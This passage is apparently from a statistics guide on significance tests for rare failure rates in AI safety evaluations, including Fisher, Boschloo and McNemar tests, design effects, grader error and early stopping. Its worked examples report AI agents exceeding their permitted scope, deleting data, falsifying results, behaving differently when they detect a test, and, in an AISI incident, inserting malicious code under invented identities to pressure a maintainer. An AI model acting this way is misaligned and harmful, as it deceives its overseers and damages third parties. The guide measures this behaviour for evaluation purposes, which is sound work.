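| Boschloo's test | Runs per model | 0.044 |
| Fisher's exact test | Runs per model and total failures | 0.059 |

### The pooled z-test

The null hypothesis is now that both models have the same failure rate, whatever that rate is. The pooled z-test estimates it by combining the two sets of runs. If the models fail k1 times in n1 runs and k2 times in n2 runs, the pooled rate is p̂ = (k1 + k2)/(n1 + n2), and

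z = (k2/n2 − k1/n1) / √(p̂(1−p̂)(1/n1 + 1/n2)).

If one model fails 0 of 100 trials and another fails 5 of 100, the pooled failure rate is 2.5% and z = 0.05/0.0221 = 2.26. Under the normal distribution, this corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of 0.024.

Skewness causes less error here than in a test against a fixed baseline. When two models with the same failure rate are run the same number of times, each is equally likely to have the higher count by any given margin, so the difference between the counts has a symmetric distribution. Skewness becomes a problem again when the numbers of runs are very different. If an old model fails 10 times in 1,000 runs and a new one fails 4 times in 100, z is 2.55 and the one-tailed p-value is 0.005, but Fisher's exact test gives 0.03.

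### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test avoids estimating the common rate by taking the total number of failures as given. Imagine all 200 runs in a bag, with 5 of them marked as failures. If the two models are equally reliable, model A's 100 runs are a random half of the bag, and the probability that this half contains none of the five failures is

100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198 × 97/197 × 96/196 = 0.0297.

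The opposite result, with all five failures in A's runs, is equally probable, so the two-tailed p-value is 0.059. When both models have the same number of runs, the different definitions of a two-tailed p-value give the same result.

Fisher's test is conservative here because a small number of failures can be split between two models in only a few ways. With 100 runs per model, the most uneven split of five failures has a p-value of 0.059, so a comparison with five or fewer failures in total can't be significant at the 5% level. If both models fail 2% of the time, 79% of comparisons this size will have five or fewer failures, and the false-alarm rate will be about 0.5% instead of the intended 5%.

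### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Evaluators normally choose the number of runs in advance, but not the number of failures. In 1945 the statistician George Barnard proposed a test that treats only the number of runs as fixed. It ranks every possible pair of failure counts from least to most extreme, for instance by z. For any assumed common failure rate, the binomial formula gives the probability of a pair at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the highest such probability over all possible common rates, so the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the true common rate is.

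R. D. Boschloo's 1970 version ranks the pairs of failure counts by their Fisher p-values instead. For 0 failures against 5, Fisher's p-value is 0.059. If both models have the same failure rate, the probability of getting a Fisher p-value that low or lower is at most 0.059, and usually much lower. Boschloo's p-value is the highest this probability reaches at any shared failure rate, so it can never exceed Fisher's. For 0 against 5, it is 0.044.

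That worst case occurs at a common failure rate of about 37%, which is implausible given 5 failures in 200 runs. At a common rate of 2.5%, a result this extreme has a probability of only 1.9%. In 1994, Roger Berger and Dennis Boos suggested searching only the rates inside a very wide confidence interval, then adding a small amount to the p-value to account for the chance that the interval misses the true rate. For rare failures, this lowers the p-value further.

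The table below shows what each test does at the 5% level with 100 runs per model.

| Test | Failures needed against zero | Actual false-alarm rate if both models fail 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | 4 | 4.0% |
| Boschloo's test | 5 | about 1.5% |
| Fisher's exact test | 6 | 0.5% |

On these figures the pooled z-test looks like the best of the three, since its false-alarm rate comes closest to the permitted limit without exceeding it. Fisher's defenders object that this rate is an average over evaluations with different total numbers of failures. The total reflects how much information an evaluation has collected but gives almost no information about which model is worse, so they compare each result only with other ways of dividing the same total between the models. If two models have equal failure rates and four failures between them, all four fall on the same model 12%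 of the time, yet the z-test gives 0 against 4 a p-value of 0.043. Barnard eventually accepted Fisher's view and gave up his own test.

A release rule applies to many evaluations with different totals, and a rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% misses more models that really are worse. Boschloo's test therefore seems the better choice for a release rule, because it keeps Fisher's guarantee and detects everything that Fisher's test detects. Fisher's test is still useful, partly because it is simple enough to do in your head when failures are rare.

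### A coin toss for each failure

When failures are rare and both models make the same number of runs, each count approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If both have expected count λ, the probability that A fails a times and B fails b times is

e^(−2λ) × λ^(a+b) / (a! × b!).

The total t = a + b follows a Poisson distribution with expected count 2λ, so its probability is e^(−2λ) × (2λ)^t / t!. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of this particular split, given the total:

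t!/(a! × b!) × (1/2)^t.

The unknown rate and the number of runs cancel out, leaving the probability of getting a heads and b tails in t tosses of a fair coin. Each toss represents a failure, which is equally likely to come from either model.

If each failure is equally likely to come from either model, the probability that five failures all come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which is just above the 5% level. For six failures, the probability is 3.1%, which is below it. A three-standard-deviation threshold, 0.27% for a normal distribution, requires 10 failures against none, since 9 against none has a probability of 0.39%. The next table gives the same thresholds for cases where the better model has also failed a few times.

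| Failures of the better model | Failures of the worse model needed for p below 0.05 | Needed for p below 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 21 |

These thresholds hold whether each model has 100 runs or 100,000, as long as failures are rare. In small evaluations, the shortcut gives a slightly higher p-value than Fisher's test (0.0625 instead of 0.059 for the example above), because a run can fail only once. For the pooled z-test, z is approximately (b − a)/√(a + b) when failures are rare, so counts of 0 and 4 differ by about two standard deviations, and counts of 0 and 9 by about three.

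If the two models have the same failure rate but different numbers of runs, n1 and n2, each failure falls on the second model with probability n2/(n1 + n2) instead of 1/2. We can use this probability to calculate how much an estimated baseline weakens the evidence from 5 failures in 200 runs.

| Source of the 1% baseline | One-tailed p-value for 5 failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| An earlier model with 2 failures in 200 runs | 0.23 |
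| An earlier model with 10 failures in 1,000 runs | 0.090 |
| An earlier model with 100 failures in 10,000 runs | 0.056 |
| A fixed requirement | 0.052 |

An evaluator who treats the old model's 2 failures in 200 runs as an exact failure rate of 1% understates the p-value by a factor of more than four. Running the old model 1,000 times removes most of that error. The evaluator can reuse those runs in comparisons with later models if the tasks and the test version stay the same.

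### Models run on the same tasks

Evaluators often give two models the same tasks. Some tasks cause almost any model to fail, so the two failure counts are correlated, and a test that assumes they are independent gives a wrong estimate of the chance variation.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares two models on the same tasks and discards the tasks that both passed or both failed. Let b be the number of tasks that only A failed, and c the number that only B failed. If the models are equally reliable, each is equally likely to be the one that failed any of these b + c tasks. The exact p-value therefore comes from the binomial distribution for b + c fair coin tosses, and the normal approximation is z = (c − b)/√(b + c). Unlike Fisher's test, McNemar's treats the number of tasks on which the models differed as fixed.

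*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides a small example. Yang and Wang gave 12 models the same engineering problems, including 20 steel beams that would collapse under their loads. A model failed a beam problem if it didn't reject the beam. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 beams, while Claude Fable 5.1 failed to reject 5.

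Opus 5.5 had no failures, so the models differed on all 5 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed. McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.0625. Ignoring the pairing gives lower p-values in this case, 0.047 with Fisher's test and 0.017 with the pooled z-test, and an evaluator who used either test would report a significant difference.

Whether the difference between two models is significant usually depends on how many failures they share, which can't be worked out from the two totals. In the same set of beams, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 13 and Fable 5.1 missed 5. If the models missed no beams in common, McNemar's p-value is 0.096. If Haiku 5.5 missed all five of the beams that Fable 5.1 missed, it is 0.008. A published comparison on shared tasks should therefore include b and c, the numbers of tasks that each model alone failed, as well as the two failure rates.

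OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, reports a much larger paired comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, then had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce that step, while another model simulated the tool responses. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

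Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. Both models ran on all 54,218 tasks, so the rates are 0.063% and 0.135%, and the comparison is paired. Let b be the number of tasks where only Astra was flagged and c the number where only Sol was. If no task led to a flag for both models, b + c is 107 and z is 39/√107, or 3.8. If Sol was also flagged on all 34 of Astra's flagged tasks, b is 0, c is 39 and z is 39/√39, or 6.2. The first case is the least favourable, and its exact two-tailed p-value is about 0.0002, so the difference is significant whatever the overlap.

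It is clearer that Astra improved than by how much. OpenAI reports 53% fewer severe actions for Astra. If the two counts are treated as independent, a 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 29% to 70%. The width of the interval depends on the number of flags, 107, rather than on the tens of thousands of tasks.

The p-value also doesn't explain why the counts differ. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested on 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's on 2.8%, so Astra might have behaved better because it recognized the test more often. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task on which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, but the check can't account for awareness that a model never put into words. The calculation also treats flags on different tasks as independent, and correlated flags would reduce z.

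### Testing published differences

The UK AI Security Institute measures models' capability by counting how often they complete an entire attack on a simulated computer network. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly completed one such simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives a later result of 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, two-tailed p = 0.37). With only 10 attempts per version, the later version would have needed 9 successes to reach the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 40 attempts per version.

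Some differences between models are very large. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a newer and harder simulation in all 11 of its uninterrupted attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Against 11 out of 11, two unsuccessful attempts by Sol would be enough for significance at the 5% level. However, a setup error gave both Astra models more network access at the start than the institute had intended. No significance test can correct for that, so the comparison is fair only if Sol had the same extra access.

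The institute has also tested how often OpenAI's models attack software outside the permitted scope of a simulated security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios with five runs each, which implies up to 500 runs per model. Astra's percentage matches 146 of 500 exactly. No whole number out of 500 gives Sol's 6.3%, so Sol probably had slightly fewer runs, perhaps with 31 attacks in about 490.

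With those reconstructed counts, z is about 9.4. Five runs of the same scenario are not five independent observations, but z would still be above 4 if each set of five counted as one run. The difference between Astra and Sol does not depend on the missing run counts.

The evidence for a difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 is weaker. Souly and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller subset of scenarios and say they expect the result to be indicative. If Sol's 6.3% rate also applied to that subset, zero attacks in about 60 independent runs would be significantly lower. A better test would compare the two models on the same subset, scenario by scenario.

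Souly and colleagues also tested Astra with and without clearer instructions, using the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations in early testing. Adding a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The pooled z is 4.7, and Fisher's p-value is below 0.0001. Because the researchers picked scenarios with many violations, 52% is not Astra's typical rate, but both conditions used the same ten scenarios.

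The system card also quotes the institute's figures for what seems to be an earlier round of this evaluation, with 60 violations in 499 runs and 2 in 500 under clearer instructions. Astra's rate without the clarification was therefore 12% in that round, compared with 29.2% in the later one. If all the runs are treated as independent, the two rates differ by 6.7 standard deviations, even though they come from the same model. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic after early testing, which may explain some of the gap, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same behaviour. If one model had been tested in the earlier round and another in the later one, a reader could easily have mistaken a change in the test for a difference between the models.

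Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported to OpenAI that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task and Sol in 36 of 100. If the two were equally likely to falsify data, each of the 53 cases would have had about a 1% chance of being Sol's, so we would expect about half a case from Sol, not 36. Chance plainly does not explain the difference. Apollo nevertheless does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

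### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Two-sample comparisons need far more runs than most safety evaluations make. To detect a change from rate p1 to rate p2, the usual approximation for the number of runs per model is

n = (c1 + c2)² × (p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)) / (p1 − p2)²,

where c1 is 1.645 for a one-tailed test at the 5% level or 1.96 for a two-tailed one, and c2 is 0.84 for 80% power. Kaur considers a model that fails on 1% of prompts and a successor that fails on 0.5%. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-tailed test, or 4,670 in a two-tailed test. At 3,679 prompts the expected counts are about 37 failures against 18.

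All eight prompt collections that Kaur examined are far too small to detect the halving reliably. In simulations, the smallest, with 250 prompts, detected it 14.9% of the time, AdvBench, with 520, 22.6%, and the largest, with 2,100, 59.3%. A collection too small for this comparison can still put a useful upper bound on a single model's failure rate, as AdvBench does when a model has no failures on it.

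Larger changes take fewer runs to detect, but a rise from 1% to 3% still takes about 765 runs per model in a two-tailed test. With 200 runs per model, Fisher's test detects that rise in only 17% of evaluations, so about five in six would report no significant difference even though the new model fails three times as often. When the 1% is a fixed baseline, the detection rate is 56%.

A confidence interval shows how large a difference between the models is compatible with the counts. Suppose the old model fails 2 times in 200 runs and the new one 5 times in 200. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.45. Inverting the same test gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 26 for the new model's failure rate divided by the old one's. The result is therefore compatible with the new model failing less than half as often as the old one, or 26 times as often.

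OpenAI reports that Astra's regression on hateful content in one set of image tests "is not statistically significant". This may mean that the test was large and the two models performed almost identically, or that the test was so small that it was unlikely to detect a regression. Readers need the confidence interval for the difference to tell which.

To claim that two models are about equally safe, an evaluator has to choose a margin and show that the difference is smaller, as in a non-inferiority test. Suppose the claim is that the new model fails less than twice as often as the old one. If it actually failed exactly twice as often, each failure would have a 2/3 chance of being the new model's. It would then have 15 or fewer of 30 failures 4.3% of the time, so a result of 15 failures each would support the claim at the 5% level. At a failure rate of 1%, getting 30 failures takes about 1,500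 runs of each model. Even if the two models had identical failure rates, the new one would have more than 15 of the 30 failures in 43% of such evaluations, and the test would not support the claim.

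## Repeated runs, shared prompts and grading errors

The p-value of 0.052 for 5 failures in 200 runs assumes that every run has the same 1% chance of failing, that the runs are independent, and that the grader scores each one correctly. Evaluations often break these assumptions.

If an evaluator draws a new prompt at random for every run, each run has the same overall chance of failing, and the number of failures is binomial even if some prompts fail more often than others. The count varies more than the binomial distribution predicts when a single cause can produce several failures. This can happen when an evaluator runs each prompt ten times, makes fifty prompts by filling in one template, counts several harmful actions from a single run, or collects hundreds of answers from one fine-tuned model.

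Kaur considers an extreme case in which a model detects that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole evaluation. Every run then depends on that policy, so adding prompts does not make the runs independent.

### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator makes m runs on each prompt, and the scores of any two runs on the same prompt have correlation ρ. Each score is 1 or 0, with variance p(1−p), so two runs on the same prompt have covariance ρp(1−p). In the variance of a sum, every pair's covariance counts twice, which gives m(m−1) covariance terms for each prompt. The variance of the number of failures on one prompt is therefore

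mp(1−p) + m(m−1)ρp(1−p) = mp(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. If different prompts are independent, it multiplies the variance of the whole count, so z is divided by its square root.

| Runs per prompt | Correlation, ρ | Design effect | What 3 standard deviations become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
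| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same prompt is large when failures are rare. If one run fails, the probability that another run on the same prompt also fails is p + ρ(1−p), where p is the average failure rate and ρ is the correlation. At a 1% failure rate and a correlation of 0.1, that is 10.9%, about eleven times the average rate. Evaluators can estimate ρ with few extra runs by rerunning only the prompts that failed. If about one in ten of those reruns fails, ρ is about 0.1.

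Suppose the 200 runs in the running example are ten runs on each of 20 prompts. If ρ = 0.1, they estimate the average failure rate over prompts of this kind as precisely as about 105 independent runs would, and z falls from 2.13 to 1.55.

The same formula applies when different prompts share a template. If an evaluator makes 200 prompts from ten templates and runs each prompt once, m is 20.

### The beta-binomial model

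Dividing z by the square root of the design effect fixes the standard deviation, but it still relies on the normal curve, which fits small counts badly. The beta-binomial model avoids the normal curve. It gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is p = a/(a+b), and the correlation between runs on the same prompt is ρ = 1/(a+b+1). The probability of k failures in m runs on one prompt is

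P(k) = m!/(k!(m−k)!) × B(a+k, b+m−k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, which statistical software provides. A short program can combine these probabilities over all the prompts to get the exact distribution of the total.

For 20 prompts with ten runs each, a 1% baseline and ρ = 0.1, the parameters are a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. The probability of 5 or more failures is 0.108, about twice the binomial figure of 0.052. Correcting only the standard deviation gives a z of 1.55 and a probability of 0.061, which leaves most of the error in place. The false-alarm rate for a threshold of 6 failures rises from 1.6% with independent runs to 5.9%, so a test at the 5% level needs a threshold of 7.

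Shared prompts also weaken the evidence from clean results. Zero failures in 200 independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but under this beta-binomial model the bound is 2.1%. That figure depends on the assumed shape of the beta distribution, which a clean result can't confirm. If instead a few prompts always cause the failure and the rest never do, ten clean runs on a prompt provide no more evidence than one, and 20 clean prompts give an upper bound of 14%.

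Even a few failures give some information about ρ, because ρ affects how they are spread across prompts. If the runs are independent, 5 failures fall on five different prompts 61% of the time, and all fall on the same prompt about twice in a million evaluations. With ρ = 0.1, they fall on five different prompts only 2.5% of the time. An evaluation report should therefore give the number of failures on each prompt as well as the total, since "5 failures in 200 runs" could mean a weakness across many prompts or a problem with just one.

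### Actions, runs or incidents

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute tested seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

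The evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than Sol depends on the unit.

| Unit | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two-tailed p-value (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.034 |

The calculation for the actions treats each of the 19 as an independent event with a 43/78 chance of being Mythos 5's. The actions are not independent, because an agent that has invented one false identity to get its code accepted is likely to invent another. Fisher's exact test on the runs gives a p-value ten times higher, which is still too low.

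The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. A faulty task prompt also led agents in a number of runs to believe they could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. If the evaluator counts connected lines of activity instead of cases, each model may have only one or two, and no test could distinguish the models.

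For most decisions about a model, the run is the best unit to start from, because a developer wants to know how often a deployed agent will do something unsanctioned during a task. Measured by run, Mythos 5's rate is 21%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The runs were linked, so the real uncertainty is wider, but the data do not show by how much. The number of unsanctioned actions is still worth reporting as a measure of severity, since a run with eight is worse than a run with one. The uncertainty about the rate does not make the incident less serious, because the records establish that an agent took these actions without the need for a statistical test. The institute says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

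### Several answers from one prompt or one model

An older case shows how much the choice of unit can change an interval. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes the model's safety tests, reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five sampled responses for each prompt. Counting each prompt once gives a rate of 1.2% and an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%.

The evaluation produced 1,640 responses, five for each of 328 prompts, but treating them as independent can make the failure rate look more precise than it is. The four flagged prompts could account for between 4 and 20 flagged responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If all five responses to each of those prompts were bad, the rate per response would be 1.2%, the same as the rate per prompt. An interval based on 20 failures in 1,640 independent responses would run from 0.7% to 1.9%, less than half the width of the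 interval for 4 failures in 328 prompts, although the extra responses would have added no information about how many other prompts cause failures. With perfect correlation between responses to the same prompt and m = 5, the design effect is 5, so the effective sample size is 328.

In research on emergent misalignment, answers can share a trained model as well as a prompt. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ a lot in how often they do this. A researcher studying the effect of the training data must therefore treat the trained model as the unit of analysis, however many answers each model gives.

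Suppose a researcher trains four models on insecure code and four on secure code, then samples 500 answers from each model. The insecure-code models give 0, 2, 3 and 31 harmful answers, and the secure-code models give 0, 1, 1 and 2. A test that compares the totals, 36 and 4, and treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million.

A permutation test treats the models as the units. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, all equally probable if the training data makes no difference. The totals are at least as uneven as 36 against 4 in 24 of these divisions, because almost all of the gap comes from one model. The p-value is therefore 24/70, or 0.34. With three models in each group there are 20 possible divisions, so the two-tailed p-value can't go below 0.10, however many answers each model gives.

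If a developer is instead deciding whether to release the one model with 31 harmful answers, the relevant data are that model's answers, because that model is the product.

### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

Benchmark researchers have several methods for grouped data, most of them developed for scores far from 0%. One is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions. It adds up each prompt's deviations from the overall average before squaring the total, so failures on the same prompt raise the standard error more than failures spread across prompts.

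This estimate is erratic when failures are rare. If the 5 failures all come from one of the 20 prompts, clustering raises the standard error of the failure rate from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the 95% interval extends well below zero. If they come from five different prompts, the clustered standard error is slightly smaller than the ordinary one. If there are no failures, the clustered standard error is zero.

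Bowyer and colleagues, whose simulations with independent questions showed that normal-theory intervals miss the true value too often, also simulated clustered questions. They drew overall success rates as before, then drew each task's own rate from a beta distribution around the overall rate, as in the beta-binomial model. A random number, d, controls how similar the tasks' rates are, with ρ = 1/(d+1) in the notation above. Since d averages 1, the typical correlation is around a half, much stronger than the 0.1 used here. In small evaluations, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian analysis based on the clustered model gave the right coverage at every size.

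The Bayesian method had an advantage in that experiment because its prior was the same distribution that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors, and report that Bayesian coverage generally fell no lower than that of the normal-theory methods. This comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that Bayesian coverage is good at a failure rate of 1%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for this kind of analysis. It models runs within questions, questions within subject areas, and so on. Each group gets its own estimate, which the model pulls towards the average of similar groups, most strongly where the group has little data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is 78%, because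 most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two scores.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group. With so few data points, the prior almost entirely determines the estimated rate of a rare failure, because a model that fails 1% of the time shows no failures in 82% of 20-run evaluations.

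The priors in their examples suit benchmark scores, but used unchanged on rare failures they give estimates that are much too high. The overall average has a standard normal prior on the log-odds scale, where log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). This prior is centred on 50%, with 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%, and it gives rates below 1% a probability of about 2 in a million. If it were applied directly to a single failure rate, the most probable log-odds after 5 failures in 200 runs would correspond to a rate of about 4%, although the observed rate is 2.5%. After no failures in 200 runs, they would correspond to about 2%. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to check what their priors imply and to draw on past experience, so an evaluator can fix this within the framework by centring the prior near the failure rates of earlier models.

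Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. It treats the models as performing the same if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose an old model fails 100 times in 10,000 runs and a new one fails twice in 200. The intervals are roughly 0.8% to 1.2% and 0.1% to 3.6%, so the rule declares the models equivalent even though the new one could be failing three times as often. Running one model fewer times widens its interval, which makes it more likely to contain the other's.

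*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the test might have included.

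The effect of correlation between runs depends on which failure rate the evaluator wants. With 20 prompts run ten times each, an evaluator estimating the failure rate over similar prompts must allow for chance in which 20 were chosen. The variance is then 1 + 9ρ times the binomial figure for independent runs, a multiplier called the design effect. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 prompts, the only variation is within each prompt, and the variance is (1−ρ) times the binomial figure. With ρ = 0.1, these factors are 1.9 and 0.9. Safety evaluators nearly always want the rate over similar prompts, because users will not restrict themselves to the evaluator's prompts.

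Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random quantity and estimate how much results vary between and within questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example in which the models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same table question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. An evaluator would therefore learn more from writing new table questions than from repeating the existing ones.

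The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions. NIST says the models also provide some ways to check those assumptions, which is true when there are plenty of right and wrong answers. Five failures are too few to show whether prompt difficulties follow the assumed distribution, and with no failures the standard fitting method has no finite estimate of the log-odds.

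*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits mixed models with a separate intercept for each prompt to repeated runs on several benchmarks, including SafetyBench. It reports odds ratios with Wald intervals, which rely on a normal approximation. That approximation is harmless for common outcomes, but an evaluator with only a handful of failures would do better to use the beta-binomial model with a range of plausible values for ρ.

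### Errors by the grader

Most large evaluations use a language model to decide which runs failed, and it makes mistakes of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is p, the proportion of runs that the grader flags is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

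Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. In 10,000 runs there are about 10 real failures, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 9,990 acceptable runs, or about 50. Of the 59 flags, 85% are false, and the flagged rate of 0.59% is six times the true rate. A grader that is right about more than 99% of runs can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags, because acceptable runs far outnumber failures.

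False flags also make changes in the true failure rate harder to detect. If the true rate triples to 0.3%, the flagged rate rises from 0.59% to 0.77%, an increase of less than a third.

Reading the flagged runs by hand removes false positives but does not find failures the grader missed. A careful reader of the 59 flags would discard the 50 false ones, as UK AISI's reviewers did with the sabotage flags they attributed to grader errors. But the reader would not see the tenth failure, which is among the 9,941 unflagged runs. If the grader's sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%, the same reader would confirm 5 failures instead of 9 and could not detect the difference from the flagged runs alone. An upper bound based on confirmed failures must therefore be divided by the sensitivity. Zero confirmed failures in 200 runs bounds the failure rate at 1.7% if sensitivity is 90%, and at 3.0% if it is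 50%.

The baseline for a test also depends on whether the evaluator checks the flags, because the null hypothesis has to predict whatever the evaluator counts. With the same grader and a true failure rate of 1%, a count of 5 in 200 runs can have three different p-values, depending on what is counted.

| What the evaluator counts | Expected count at a true rate of 1% | One-tailed p-value for 5 |
|---|---|---|
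| Failures, with a perfect grader | 2.0 | 0.052 |
| Automated flags, unchecked | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Automated flags confirmed by hand | 1.8 | 0.036 |

Five flags are significant at the 5% level if checking confirms them all, because the grader would have missed some failures, but five unchecked flags are unremarkable. If the 1% comes from an earlier model, the evaluator should score both models with the same grader and check both sets of flags in the same way. Kaur points out that a scoring rule defines the event it counts, so a stricter grader that flags borderline answers raises the measured failure rate even if the model hasn't changed.

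Two models scored by the same grader can still appear to differ when they don't, because the grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Suppose neither model ever fails, but the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's runs and 1% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes longer answers. After 10,000 runs each, the counts are about 50 and 100, a difference of about four standard deviations. Adding more runs would make this false difference more statistically significant, since it wouldn't change the grader's error rates.

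Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that tests on uncorrected grader scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk peaked when the grader agreed almost perfectly with humans, so high agreement does not prevent false positives. The risk did not disappear entirely with yes-or-no scores. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's scores for all the runs and subtracts the grader's bias, estimated from a smaller sample that people have also scored.

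It is hard to get a useful human-scored sample when failures are rare. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and one of the worked examples uses 25 for 80 items. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even 200 randomly chosen runs contain no real failures 82% of the time, so they usually can't be used to estimate sensitivity. They don't give a precise enough estimate of specificity either. If people check 200 acceptable runs and find no false flags, the false-flag rate could still be 1.5%, which is 15 times the failure rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

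Evaluators can measure sensitivity more efficiently by giving the grader records that are known to contain failures. If the grader catches 20 out of 20 independent examples, its sensitivity is at least 86% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to failures like the planted ones, and subtle sabotage may be much harder to recognise than an example written to test the grader. For specificity, reading every flagged record is usually easier than estimating the false-flag rate precisely enough to correct the failure count.

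## Fixing the test before the evaluation is run

A rule that flags 6 or more failures in 200 runs raises a false alarm in 1.6% of evaluations when the true failure rate is 1%. That figure applies if the evaluator chose the behaviour, the number of runs and the cut-off before seeing any results. Making those choices based on the count raises the false-alarm rate, and readers of the published result usually can't tell by how much.

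### Stopping when the count looks high

Suppose an evaluator checks the failure count after every run and stops once it is at least two standard deviations above the expected count. At a 1% baseline failure rate, a single failure in the first 17 runs is enough to stop, because the expected count is still at most 0.17. The chance of at least one failure in 17 runs is 1 − 0.99^17, or 16%. Under a three-standard-deviation rule, one failure in the first 9 runs is enough, which has a 9% chance of happening.

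An evaluator who gets through those runs without a false alarm can still get one later. Two failures by run 53 trigger the rule, as do three by run 100, four by run 153 and five by run 200. The overall chance of a false alarm within 200 runs is 25%, compared with 5.2% for a single check at the end.

Even with exact p-values, an evaluator who stops as soon as the one-tailed p-value is 0.05 or less has a 14% chance of a false alarm by run 200. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false alarm is eventually certain if there is no limit on the number of runs.

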